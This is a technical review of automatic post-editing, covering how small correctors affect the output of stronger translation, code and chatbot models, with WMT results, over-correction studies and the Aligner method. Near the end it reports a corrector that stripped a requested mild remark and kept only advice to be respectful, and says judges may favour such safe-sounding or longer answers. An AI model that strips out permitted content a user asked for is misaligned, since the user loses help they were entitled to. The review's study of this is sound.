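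Even when the numbers are sound, a metric based on overlap can score good edits as errors, as edit rate did with the German sentence about primitive values. One entry in the 2018 neural task changed 448 of 1,023 translations. By TER, 342 of those became worse and only 50 became better, and the edit rate of the whole text rose from 16.84 to 18.86. Yet human judges gave the edited text 89.5 out of 100 and the unedited translations 90.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the changes that TER scored as worse were probably harmless rewording.

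Chatterjee's group tested for this more generally by adding a second reference, a human translation made independently of the machine's draft. If a corrector's unnecessary changes were good alternatives, the second reference should lower the corrected text's edit rate more than the raw text's. It did for statistical translations, where the raw text's edit rate fell by 0.48 points and the best corrected text's by 0.97. For neural translations, the raw text's edit rate fell more, by 0.57 points against 0.43 for the corrected text. One extra reference can match only a few of the possible good wordings, so the test could have missed some improvements, but it showed no sign of them in neural translation, where correction struggled.

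Overlap scores can also overstate the improvement from a corrector that has learned the post-editors' habits. The best neural entry of 2018 gained 0.38 points against the post-edits but nothing against the independent translations. *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Federmann and colleagues, 2019) reports a more robust gain for that year's winner, of 0.78 points against the post-edits and 0.58 against the independent translations.

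Learned metrics without references avoid the problem of wording but have their own biases. In one test in the 2025 findings, translations start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text, and the version of COMET used for the correction task was among the metrics that often scored them highly. Zerva and colleagues found that an earlier entry based on the same metric often gave higher scores to word-for-word translations of idioms, even when these lost the meaning. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so a corrector can raise such a score through style alone. The risk is greater if the corrector chooses its output with the same metric or a closely related one, because it will tend to select texts that the metric overrates.

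Both complaints are partly right. The 2025 winner probably made a small real improvement, since it has some support from BLEURT, which uses references. The findings include no human scores for any of the corrected texts, so nobody can say how much of the 0.020 a reader would notice.

### What a fair comparison needs

The evaluation should include at least one metric that was not used to build, train or run the corrector, and that differs in kind from any metric that was. One COMET metric is a poor check on another, because both learned from similar human ratings and may make the same mistakes.

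Human judgement is the more important check, and WMT's earlier tasks show a practical way to get it. In 2018, judges saw a source sentence and one translation, and scored from 0 to 100 how much of the meaning the translation conveyed. The organisers mixed the unedited translations and human post-edits in with the corrected ones, which gave the scale a floor and a rough ceiling. When several systems produced the same text, judges scored it only once. This reduced the neural task from 7,161 items to 2,916, because cautious correctors leave most translations alone. Twelve people did all the scoring for both 2018 tasks in 64 hours. A developer with one corrector can reduce the scoring even further, since only the outputs it changed need a new score.

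The comparison should also include the corrector's own answer, made without seeing the draft. In translation this is called the *retranslation baseline*. It directly measures the capability gap and shows whether the draft helps. If the corrector does as well without the draft, there is no reason to call the step correction, and the developer might do better to replace the generator.

In the 2025 task, Gemma's retranslations had the same average COMET score as the translations it was supposed to correct, so by that metric it was no weaker than the mixture of generators. With the draft and the error marks, it scored no higher on COMET than when it translated from scratch, and slightly lower on BLEURT and chrF. The findings of the earlier tasks do not include a retranslation baseline, so some of the 11-point gain of 2020, for instance, may have come from correctors that were better translators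 than the generator.

A retranslation should be scored by humans or against independent references, rather than against post-edits as in those tasks. Against post-edits, even an excellent retranslation would probably score much worse than the uncorrected output, only because it did not start from the same draft. The neural German translations of 2018 were 16.84 edits per 100 words from their post-edits and 42.24 from the independent human translations.

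### Fewer errors or harder errors

The gains may have shrunk because better generators leave fewer errors to fix, which lowers the share of wrong outputs in the break-even rule, or because the remaining errors are harder to find and repair, which lowers the fix rate. We can partly separate these explanations using the published counts. A translation that the post-editor left unchanged already has a TER of zero and cannot improve, so every translation that did improve had needed editing. The table gives the percentage of translations needing editing that the best entry by TER improved.

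| Task | Translations that needed editing | Improved by the best entry | Made worse by the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, statistical German | 1,700 of 2,000 | 1,111 (65%) | 331 |
| 2018, neural German | 766 of 1,023 | 131 (17%) | 77 |
| 2019, neural German, same test set | 766 of 1,023 | 187 (24%) | 110 |
| 2019, neural Russian | 395 of 1,023 | 17 (4%) | 49 |

The share of German translations that needed editing fell only from 85% for the statistical system to 75% for the neural one. Among the translations that needed editing, the share that the best corrector improved fell from 65% to 17%, which fewer errors alone cannot explain.

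In human scores from the same year, the smaller number of errors explains more of the drop in the corrector's gain. Judges gave the raw statistical translations 75.9, the best corrected version 93.3 and the human post-edits 95.9, so the corrector gained 17.4 points and closed 87% of the gap between raw and post-edited text. For the neural translations the gap was only six points, and the best corrector gained 0.9. If it had still closed 87% of the gap, it would have gained about 5.2 points. The smaller gap therefore accounts for the drop from 17.4 points to about 5.2, and the corrector's poorer success in closing that gap accounts for the rest.

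Harder errors don't explain all of this second loss, because entrants also had fewer than 14,000 human-corrected examples for the neural system, compared with 28,000 for the statistical one. A change in the type of error would also explain it. Neural systems make fewer word-order mistakes, so a larger share of their mistakes are in word choice, and Chatterjee's group suggested that correctors were less reliable on these.

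The two Marathi tasks also suggest that the number of errors alone doesn't explain the results. The raw translations covered the same subjects in both years but needed more editing in 2023, with a TER of 26.60 against 20.28 in 2022. Yet the best 2022 entry improved the translations by 3.49 points, while the best official 2023 entry made them 1.13 points worse. The comparison isn't clean, because scores on BLEU, another overlap measure, were slightly better for the 2023 raw translations.

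How hard an error is to fix also depends on the corrector. The 2019 German task reused the 2018 test set, so the errors were identical, yet the best gain rose from 0.38 to 0.78 points. Judges rated the 2019 winner's output halfway between the raw translations and the human post-edits, although the main statistical analysis found no significant difference between the winner's output and the raw translations.

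Lavie describes a repeating pattern consistent with this. Neural correctors improved statistical translations but at first had difficulty improving neural ones. Correctors built on language models then improved neural translations in 2024, but had difficulty in 2025, when the translations also came from language models. One plausible reason is that a corrector tends to have the same weaknesses as a translation system of its own generation. An older corrector might not share those weaknesses, but it would have to recognise errors made by a better system.

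A developer can tell which problem a pipeline has by collecting wrong outputs from the old and new generators and running the same corrector on both sets. If the corrector fixes the same share of each, the errors have become rarer but no harder to fix, and the corrector may still be useful on outputs that are likely to be wrong. If it fixes a much smaller share of the new errors, sending it fewer outputs will limit the damage, but fixing the remaining errors will take a better corrector or information that the generator did not have.

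## When a weaker editor makes good output worse

Language models asked to improve a text usually rewrite some of it even when they find nothing to fix. When a better model wrote the text, many of these changes replace good wording with worse. This over-correction is why a weak editor has a high break rate.

### How over-correction happens

A human post-editor typically replaces a word after deciding that it is wrong, but a language model has no built-in step for making that decision. It rewrites the whole text, picking each word based on how likely it is given the source, the draft and what the model has written so far. Having the draft to copy makes its wording more likely, so the model keeps much of it. But where another word is still much more likely, the model writes that word, whether or not the draft's was wrong. *Alirector* (Yang and Quan, 2024) gives a similar explanation for over-correction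 in Chinese grammar correction, where models tend to replace rare words with more frequent ones.

A simple calculation shows why this hurts good drafts. Suppose a share *a* of the draft's words are right. The editor rewrites a share *q* of the words without regard to where the errors are, and each replacement is right with probability *r*. Then

accuracy after editing = (1 − q)a + qr

If the editor rewrites a fraction q of the draft, accuracy moves a fraction q of the way from the draft's accuracy to the editor's. Suppose a 1,000-word draft is 95% right, and an editor that is right 85% of the time rewrites a quarter of it. The editor fixes about 11 of the 50 wrong words and breaks about 36 of the 950 right ones, so accuracy falls to 92.5%.

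If an editor places its changes at random, c is qr and b is q(1 − r) in the break-even rule, so the break-even accuracy is r. Such an editor helps only if it is more accurate than the draft. A weaker editor has to target the errors, and whether it can help depends on how much better than chance it is at finding them.

### A weak editor on a strong translation

Tan and colleagues had a strong model, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), and a weak one, Qwen2.5-14B (14 billion), translate literary texts in seven language pairs. Each model then edited its own translations and the other's, one sentence at a time. It had the full source and draft, and a general instruction to improve the translation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the errors. The score is 100 minus the weighted number of errors per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

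| Draft by | Edited by | Draft | After one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-14B | 85.7 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | 64.8 | 83.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 | 65.1 | 66.1 |

One editing pass by the weak model raised the error rate of DeepSeek's translations from about 14 weighted errors per 1,000 tokens to about 24. The two models' own translations were 20.9 points apart, and the edit lost 9.8 of those points, so the edited text was about halfway between them in quality.

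Tan's group describes two effects. In the *ceiling effect*, the editor's strength largely determines how good the text can become. DeepSeek raised Qwen's drafts by 18 points in one pass, and after three passes they scored higher than DeepSeek's own unedited translations. Qwen never improved its own drafts by more than 2.8 points. In the *anchor effect*, the draft keeps influencing the result. Qwen's edits of DeepSeek's text still scored 11 points above Qwen's own translations, and DeepSeek did slightly better editing its own drafts than editing Qwen's.

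The anchor effect departs from the arithmetic of repeated passes, in which the starting point eventually stops mattering. After three passes by Qwen, text that started as DeepSeek's was still more than nine points better than text that started as Qwen's. The second and third passes together lowered the score by only another 0.4 points. Since nearly all the damage came in the first pass, limiting a weak editor to a single pass would have prevented very little of it.

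The mixing formula correctly predicts a loss but probably underestimates it. Qwen changed about 25% of the tokens in its own drafts on the first pass. If it changed the same share of DeepSeek's, the formula predicts a loss of about five points, half the actual loss. The actual loss may be larger because Qwen rewrote more of a draft that was unlike its own, and because a single bad word can spoil the phrase around it.

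This result comes from one pair of models, both from 2024, working on literary text, where sentences can be phrased acceptably in many ways and editors are therefore more likely to rephrase them. Only an automatic judge scored the pairings. Most models also changed more text when editing sentence by sentence than in any other setting. The ten-point loss is therefore a poor forecast for another pipeline, though other evidence supports the direction of the effect.

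In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) had language models edit human translations from English into 54 languages and language varieties. They scored the results with MetricX-24, a learned measure of error that runs from 0 (best) to 25. The unedited drafts scored 3.0. Edits by OLMo-3-32B, whose own translations scored 10.5, worsened the score to 5.1. Edits by Qwen3-8B, whose own translations scored 8.3, worsened it to 3.3. Gemma 4 31B's own translations scored 3.6, slightly worse than the drafts, but its edits improved the score to 2.9.

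These scores are biased towards unedited drafts, because each reference was a human post-edit of the same draft, and the human editors left roughly half of the drafts unchanged. Some of the apparent damage is probably harmless rewording. The same bias makes Gemma's own translations look worse than they are, so Gemma may not have been weaker than the translators whose work it improved. Even so, the models that translated worst did the most harm as editors, and OLMo's loss is too large for rewording alone to explain.

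### What the edits change

If an editor looks for mistakes, its changes should cluster where the draft is doubtful. Tan and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek's edits of its own translations. For each of 43,631 words, they recorded how confident DeepSeek was when it first wrote the word and whether it later changed that word. They calculated an AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen changed word had lower confidence than a randomly chosen unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The average was 0.503, and every language pair fell between 0.485 and 0.518.

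The test shows that the model was not going back to the places where its confidence had been low. It does not prove that the edits missed the mistakes, because low confidence is only a rough sign of error. A model can be confident and wrong, or have low confidence because two synonyms both fit.

A further test compared the probability that DeepSeek assigned to the text before and after editing. After four passes, the text's probability as target-language writing had risen by 0.057 per token on a logarithmic scale, but its probability as a translation of the source had fallen by 0.175. The model had moved the text towards what it would normally write. When the researchers started from 16 different drafts of the same document, the scores of the edited versions were also closer together than those of the drafts.

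*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) describes the same tendency in scientific prose. A model revised a text ten times under instructions to keep all the content, and its changes quickly became smaller as the text approached a form the model tends to produce. That form may be poor, so a text can stop changing without being good.

But a language model's edits don't always make a text more like the model's own first drafts. The models that Marmonier and colleagues tested translate more literally than people do. As editors, they tended to leave literal drafts alone and rewrite the more idiomatic ones, as one would expect if unfamiliar wording prompts a change. Yet most of their changes made the text less literal. When asked to improve a text, a model seems to adopt a polished style that it doesn't use when translating.

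Professional translators confirmed that polish was the main gain. They marked errors in more than a million words of the literary translations, before and after four models had edited their own work. The table shows the change in score, where higher is better. The overall score counts all errors together and is not an average of the other columns.

| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
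|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |

Only GPT-OSS-120B, which had by far the worst drafts, became more accurate. Editing did better in a second study, in which translators compared DeepSeek's drafts and edits side by side. They preferred the edited text for accuracy in 50% of passages and the draft in 16%, with the rest tied. Almost all of that advantage came from Spanish. In German, the edited text won 14 of the 27 comparisons that were not ties, which is about what chance would produce. For fluency, it won 78 of 80 across both languages. Readers who find a text more fluent may also rate it as more accurate, which could explain part of the difference between the two studies.

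These figures suggest that even a capable editor with a general instruction is poor at removing false statements, though they aren't direct evidence about weak editors because the models were editing their own work. If a developer adds an editing step to fix the generator's factual errors, an improvement in overall quality doesn't show that the step is working.

### Recognising over-correction in a pipeline

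The quickest check for a harmful editor is how much text it changes. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, gave four models the same English–Korean drafts. GPT-4o made 21 edits per 100 words and GPT-4o-mini made 24. Qwen2.5-32B made 44, and Llama 3 8B, which does not officially support Korean, made 48. The drafts had a COMET score of 0.85 against human post-edits. GPT-4o raised it to 0.91 and GPT-4o-mini to 0.87, while Qwen lowered it to 0.80 and Llama to 0.82. Three professional translators ranked GPT-4o-mini's edits about equal to the human ones.

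The open models did much worse when the prompt also contained the whole document. Llama's edits rose to 96 per 100 words. One short headline, "A final push for female equality", came back with two sentences about a World Bank strategy, taken from elsewhere in the article. The output is fluent and on topic, and COMET still gave such outputs fairly high scores, but they are easy to spot by counting the changed words.

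A high number of edits is a warning sign, but it doesn't always mean the output got worse. GPT-5.2 changed about 28% of its own literary translations and improved them. Not all models over-edit. *LangMark* (2025) gave each model 20 worked examples, and even the model that edited most made fewer changes than human linguists did.

Testing an editor on outputs that are already correct gives a clearer signal, because they need no changes. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) asked models to debug 1,512 programs that had no bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the comparison, left 48% of them unchanged and broke 9.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left 31% unchanged and broke 13.4%. For other kinds of output, a developer can run the same test on examples that people have marked as acceptable.

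For outputs that do contain errors, the useful measure is the share of the editor's changes that were needed. In an earlier debugging benchmark, GPT-5.1-Codex passed 76% of the tasks, but only 40% of the lines it edited were necessary. For text, a developer can have annotators mark the errors before the editor runs, then compare the share of its changes that fall on marked spans with the share expected by chance. If errors cover 5% of the words, an editor that makes 6% of its changes there is hardly better than random at finding errors, while one that makes 40% there is much better, even if it also makes many needless changes.

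### Restraining the editor

Making a harmful editor change less limits the damage, but it makes the editor helpful only if it blocks a larger share of the breaks than of the fixes. Break-even accuracy depends only on the ratio of the fix rate to the break rate, so a restraint that halves both rates halves the editor's effect, good or bad, without changing the break-even accuracy.

**Smaller units of editing.** Tan and colleagues found that most of the models they tested changed more of a draft when they edited it in smaller units. Asked to return a revised document of about 2,000 words, Qwen2.5-14B changed about 2.5% of its own draft. Asked for a paragraph at a time, it changed 13% on the first pass, and for a sentence at a time, 25%. Having to return a long text probably encourages copying, while a request to revise one sentence prompts the model to change it. Small units limit editing only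 when the pipeline also withholds most of them from the editor, which requires a gate.

Researchers in grammar correction have tried for years to limit unnecessary edits, because a learner's essay should come back with its errors fixed and its style intact. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) notes that the standard tests penalise a wrong correction more heavily than a missed error. Instructing the model to make minimal edits helps. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes generating several corrections and keeping only the edits that most of them share, which also helps.

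Yang and Quan trained a model to avoid unnecessary corrections. They first trained a corrector, then trained a second model to produce the right version from the original sentence and the first correction, so it had to learn which changes to keep and which to undo. They then trained the corrector to imitate the second model, so that the finished system needed only one model. On one Chinese test set, unnecessary corrections fell by about a fifth, from 462 to 366, and missed errors fell slightly, from 806 to 784. This improves the ratio of good edits to bad ones, although 366 unnecessary corrections is still a lot.

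*Giving the Old a Fresh Spin* (Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya, 2025) made the corrector keep the words that looked right. A separate quality estimation model tagged each word of a draft as OK or BAD, and the corrector had to include every unbroken run of OK words. It tracked many partial outputs as it wrote, and could finish only with one that contained all the required phrases. It could rewrite everything else. The table shows edit rates (TER) against human post-edits. The last column uses perfect tags, derived from the human corrections, instead of predicted ones.

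| English into | No correction | Corrector alone | With predicted tags | With perfect tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 19.06 | 18.91 | 18.26 | 17.74 |
| Marathi | 22.93 | 19.39 | 17.95 | 17.31 |
| Hindi | 47.43 | 21.48 | 19.62 | 19.43 |

The constraint lowered the edit rate by 0.65, 1.44 and 1.86 points. It mattered most in German, where the drafts were already good. Compared with leaving them unedited, the unconstrained corrector lowered the edit rate by only 0.15 points, and the constrained one lowered it by 0.80. Some of this gain certainly comes from preventing harmless rewording.

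The method works because it gives the corrector information it lacked, so its benefit depends on how accurate that information is. If the tagger marks a wrong word as OK, the corrector has to keep it. In German, perfect tags would have nearly doubled the constraint's gain. The tagger is most likely to miss a strong generator's errors, so the advantage may shrink as generators improve.

Another approach is to have one model list the errors and another fix only those errors. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (Wang and Wu, 2026) did this for online shopping texts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had translated. Claude Opus 4.5 marked each error's place, type and severity. An editor then had to tie every change to a listed error, under rules that the paper calls an edit contract.

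The list and the contract did little on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the editor, a plain diagnosis raised the German COMET score by 0.08 points on a 100-point scale, and adding the contract and a fuller scoring guide brought the gain to 0.18. The gain rose to 3.54 when the diagnosing model was also given similar sentences with their approved translations. With the same examples, a single model that diagnosed and repaired in one step gained 2.99. Most of the improvement came from the examples, and separating the two jobs added about half a point.

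Those examples came from the same store of company translations as the references, so an edit that copied the company's wording would raise any score based on references. The smallest editor, Gemma 3 4B, improved COMET in all six languages but lowered CometKiwi, which uses no reference, in five. The editors also received a diagnosis from a model stronger than the generator, which a laboratory checking its best model would not have. When the editors edited the German text a second time, five of the seven made it worse, even though they could stop if they saw nothing left to fix.

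Without a strong diagnosing model, a list of errors causes over-correction. Tan and colleagues had models list the errors in their own translations before revising them. Qwen2.5-14B listed 2,635 errors where the automatic judge found 1,413, and only about 9% of its entries matched one of the judge's in type, severity and place. DeepSeek-V3 listed three times as many errors as the judge, and 4% matched. For all four models, human evaluators scored the resulting revisions lower overall than those from the general instruction. Even with a sound list, the repair can go wrong. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model often altered correct parts of an answer while applying a critique.

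### Training for precise edits in code

Code makes over-editing easier to measure, because tests can show which changes were necessary. Zhan and colleagues first looked at the usual method of training a model to debug, which rewards it whenever the final program passes its tests. A one-line repair earns the same reward as a complete rewrite. As they trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way, its average edit grew from about four lines to eight, and the share of bug-free programs it left untouched fell from 31% to 21%.

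PreciseCoder, their alternative, adds a reward for edits that were necessary and effective. For each known bug, it takes the reference repair, replaces the fix for that bug with the model's version, and runs the tests. If they pass, the bug counts as repaired. PreciseCoder then finds the smallest set of the model's changed lines that still fixes the bug. *Recall* is the share of bugs repaired, and *precision* is the share of edited lines that the repair needed, with a small allowance for extra lines. The final reward gives two-thirds of the weight to passing the tests and one-third to a combination of precision and recall.

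The fix rate is the share of buggy programs that editing repairs, and the break rate is the share of correct programs that fail after editing. The break-even accuracy can therefore be calculated from the published results.

| Model and training | Buggy programs repaired | Correct programs broken | Break-even accuracy | Lines edited per bug task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before this training | 36.5% | 19.3% | 65% | 15.3 |
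| Qwen3.5-4B, tests only | 55.1% | 17.8% | 76% | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 13.5% | 80% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, tests only | 63.9% | 11.4% | 85% | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 11.8% | 84% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, tests only | 76.3% | 12.6% | 86% | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 11.1% | 88% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1% | 9.3% | 90% | 4.1 |

PreciseCoder made edits far smaller at every model size, which leaves a reviewer much less to read. It had only a modest effect on the break-even point, and none for the 9-billion-parameter model. The trained model left 52% of correct programs alone, against 31% for its tests-only counterpart, but it broke just as many, so most of the edits it had learned to avoid must have been harmless. A developer who wants safe edits has to measure how often the model breaks correct programs, as well as how small its edits are.

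By these figures, even GPT-5.6 Sol would do net harm if it debugged every program from a generator that was right more than about 90% of the time. The real threshold could be quite different, because the bugs were single faults planted in short programs and the models were told to fix something. The method also needs a reference repair and tests for every training example, which few kinds of text have.

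A stronger model can edit more precisely after reading a weaker model's reasoning. When GPT-5.6 Sol read the trained 9-billion-parameter model's reasoning before making its own repair, its edit precision rose by 4.6 points and its repair rate by 1.2 points. Reasoning from the same small model without that training lowered a 27-billion-parameter model's repair rate by 7.4 points.

### When restraint becomes under-editing

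An editor that changes almost nothing does little harm but also little good. Making an editor more restrained starts to worsen the final output when it prevents more fixes (edits that correct errors) than breaks (edits that introduce them). If a fix and a break matter equally, a developer can find this point by comparing two settings and counting the fixes and breaks among the edits that the stricter one drops. The stricter setting is better if it drops more breaks than fixes, such as 30 breaks and 12 fixes, and too strict if it drops more fixes than breaks.

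In grammar correction, telling a model to edit less can make it miss more real errors. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tested seven models with an added instruction to make minimal edits. The instruction raised the standard score, which favours precision, by 1 to 11 points for all but one model, but the share of real errors corrected fell by 6 to 22 points. Worked examples in the prompt recovered part of that loss for six models. The trade is reasonable when the missed errors are commas in an essay, but not when an editor is meant to catch dangerous instructions and misses another fifth of them.

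Filtering proposed edits has a similar limit. A system can score each edit and apply only those above a threshold. *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) notes that a higher threshold discards unreliable edits, but that no threshold can correct an error the editor never proposed to fix.

Rewards that restrain editing too much can also reduce the number of successful repairs. When Zhan and colleagues replaced their combined reward with one for tests and precision alone, the 4-billion-parameter model made smaller edits but repaired 52.3% of programs instead of 55.3%. Rewarding tests and recall gave the highest repair rate, 57.2%, but also more unnecessary lines. Compared with training on tests alone, an older method that penalises the size of an edit lowered the repair rates of the two smaller models by about two and five points,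 but did not lower the largest model's.

An editor can under-edit and over-correct at the same time. In *Confident but Wrong* (2026), Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues trained small models to correct translations from English into Sinhala. On literary text, one model left 71.5% of a sample of sentences unchanged, although all of them needed edits. Its changes to the rest did more harm than good, and the edit rate rose from 24.98 to 25.85. About half of the human corrections in its training data were purely stylistic, which may have kept it from learning to identify errors consistently.

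The researchers then added a penalty that makes the model less likely to write any word not found in the nearby part of the draft. A penalty of λ multiplies the probability of such a word by e^−λ before the probabilities are rescaled, so λ = 2.5 cuts it to about 8% of its original value. As they raised the penalty from zero, the edit rate fell steadily back to 24.98, the score of the untouched draft, but never below it. Versions that relaxed the penalty where the model was confident did worse, because its confidence did not distinguish good edits from bad ones.

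On much poorer translations, with an edit rate of 59, the same sweep gave a U-shaped curve. Moderate restraint beat both free editing and copying, so some of the model's corrections were useful once the penalty had removed the worst of the others. A developer can run this sweep on any editor whose word probabilities are adjustable, without retraining it. If the best setting just copies the draft, more restraint won't help, and the editor needs better training data or should not be in the pipeline.

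## When a smaller corrector improves a stronger generator

A weak general-purpose editor usually makes a strong generator's output worse, but small correctors trained for one job have improved the output of much larger systems. In most of these cases, the corrector had learned something the generator hadn't, such as a client's vocabulary or one system's recurring mistakes. Some correctors were also better at the task than the generator despite their size, so they are not really examples of a weak model correcting a strong one.

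### Correcting a system that had not learned the client's texts

The Canadian government's Job Bank website has to publish every job advertisement in English and French. In the 2000s it used a commercial rule-based translation system, which relied on hand-built dictionaries and grammar rules, and it employed as many as 20 people to correct the output. In *Statistical Phrase-based Post-editing*, Simard, Goutte and Isabelle (2007) trained a statistical translation system to turn the raw machine output into the version the post-editors had published, without using the original advertisement. They trained it on about half a million words, less than a week of the site's traffic. The table gives edit rates (TER), where lower is better.

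| System | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | 53.5 | 59.3 |
| Rule-based system, then corrector | 47.3 | 41.0 |
| Statistical translator trained on job ads | 53.7 | 43.9 |
| The same translator, then corrector | 53.7 | 43.9 |
| Statistical translator trained on parliamentary debates | 76.9 | 80.1 |
| The same translator, then corrector | 64.6 | 57.7 |

The corrector reduced the edits needed by about six per 100 words in French and 18 in English. But it was hardly weaker than the system it corrected. When the same statistical software translated the advertisements itself, it matched the rule-based system in French and beat it by 15 points in English. The combination still did better than either system alone, probably because the two kinds of system make different mistakes.

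The last four rows show that the corrector helped mostly by supplying the vocabulary and phrasing of job advertisements. One statistical translator was trained on 85 million words of parliamentary debates in each language, which are little help in translating advertisements, and correction improved its output by 12 and 22 points. Another was trained on the same advertisements as the corrector, and correction did not improve its output. Even after correction, the first translator's output was worse than the second's uncorrected output.

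The same team then compared the corrector with the usual way of adapting a rule-based system, writing a dictionary for the client (Isabelle, Goutte and Simard, 2007, *Domain adaptation of MT systems through automatic post-editing*). The Job Bank's own dictionary lowered the edit rate by about nine points. After a trained corrector processed the output of both versions, the version without the dictionary was only 0.5 points behind in one translation direction and 1.3 in the other. The corrector had learned almost everything useful in the dictionary from a week of human corrections. Chatterjee reports that Systran ran a post-editor on its rule-based translations in production, and that eBay used one for product titles.

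### Learning one neural system's mistakes

Neural translation systems, like correctors, learn from data, so a corrector has less to add. In *Can Automatic Post-Editing Improve NMT?*, Chollampatt, Tan and colleagues (2020) suspected that correctors had failed on neural output because they had too few human corrections to learn from. They worked with a video streaming company whose own neural system translated drama subtitles from English into German. On such subtitles, it clearly outperformed the general systems from Google, Microsoft and Systran. Volunteers had corrected its output for years, which gave the researchers 141,000 training examples, about ten times as many as the 2018 WMT neural task had supplied.

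A 262-million-parameter corrector trained on these examples lowered the edit rate from 28.1 to 23.7. It made more than trivial changes to 2,815 of 10,000 test subtitles, and five professional translators rated the different versions of these subtitles without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale for meaning, the raw translations averaged 3.4, the corrected ones 3.9 and the human post-edits 4.3. The corrector repaired misspelled names and restored phrases that the translation system had dropped, such as "to the resort".

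This is probably the best example in translation of a weaker model improving a stronger one. The paper doesn't report how well the corrector translates without a draft, but a model trained on 141,000 short subtitles would probably translate much worse than the company's system. The researchers also treated that system as a black box, so the experiment can't show whether retraining it on the same corrections would have worked as well.

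The corrector needed training on real corrections of this system's output. When the researchers trained it instead on 5.6 million artificial examples, which paired the system's translations with independent human ones, the edit rate rose to 32.8. An independent translation differs from the draft in many places where the draft was fine, so a corrector trained on these pairs learns to make unnecessary changes. The training on subtitles also didn't transfer to the 2018 WMT software translations, where the corrector raised the edit rate from 16.8 to 39.3.

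A large general model can receive this kind of knowledge in its prompt. The generator in *LangMark* was a translation system tailored to one software company's marketing texts. It made context errors, such as translating "pitch", in the sense of a sales presentation, as the German word for tar. Without examples, even the best language models of the time struggled to improve its translations. When the prompt included 20 similar sentences with their approved translations, GPT-4o raised the chrF score in six of seven languages. The largest gain was in Japanese, from 70.2 to 73.9. Given the same examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered the score in all seven. It found more of the sentences that needed correction than GPT-4o did, but it also changed many that didn't.

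### Aligner: a small corrector for chatbots

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to the helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty of chatbot answers. They trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and used them to revise the answers of 11 chatbots, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

1. Collect questions and have several open models answer them. The researchers started with 27,000 questions and kept about 57,000 question-answer pairs.
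2. Correct the answers according to written principles, and leave those that already comply. GPT-4 wrote 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama 2 70B 7%. This produced a training set of 50,000 examples.
3. Train the small model to copy. It receives a question and an answer, and the target is the same answer.
4. Train it to correct. The input has the same form, but the target is now the corrected answer.
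5. Run the finished corrector on the answers of any chatbot, without retraining it.

In mathematical terms, ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to produce a good answer from a question *x*. The corrector also receives the original answer *y*₀ and learns to produce the corrected answer *y*c by minimising the average of

−log *P*(*y*c | *y*₀, *x*)

The original answer already contains most of the content, so the small model has less to work out.

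GPT-4 and paid annotators compared the original and corrected answers. The score is the percentage of comparisons the corrected answer won minus the percentage it lost. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter corrector, averaged over two sets of questions designed to provoke harmful answers. The lengths come from a separate analysis.

| Generator | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average length, before and after |
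|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +17.5 | +26.9 | 80, 128 |
| GPT-3.5 | +8.9 | +8.2 | 68, 92 |
| Claude 2 | +63.9 | +36.2 | 26, 90 |
| Alpaca-7B | +36.6 | +58.9 | 67, 66 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.7 | +3.3 | 286, 210 |
| Average of all 11 | +21.9 | +23.8 | |

The paper's abstract gives a much higher average for helpfulness, 68.9%. That number comes from two other tests, one of empathy in emotional conversations and one based on dialogue summaries.

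Harmlessness improved most for Alpaca, which had no safety training. Llama 2 70B, which had extensive safety training, gained almost nothing from this corrector. However, the 2-billion-parameter corrector made Llama 2 70B's answers about 20 points more helpful, so a corrector's size was a poor predictor of how much it would help.

### What the judges may have rewarded

Claude 2's answers more than tripled in length and had the largest gain in helpfulness in the table. GPT-4's became 60% longer. Both models often refused these questions in one sentence, and the corrector expanded the refusals with warnings and suggestions. Judges often favour longer answers, so some of the gain may reflect length alone.

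Length can't explain all of the improvement, because Alpaca's answers improved a lot while staying the same length. Adding the smallest corrector after GPT-4 Turbo also raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 55.0% to 58.3% on a public leaderboard that adjusts for length.

A judge's preference for safe-sounding answers is harder to rule out. One test question asked for a clever way to insult someone's intelligence without offensive language. GPT-4 suggested a single mild remark and then advised the user to be respectful. The corrector removed the remark and kept the advice. A judge comparing the two answers for harm would probably favour the correction, although it no longer contains the insult the user asked for.

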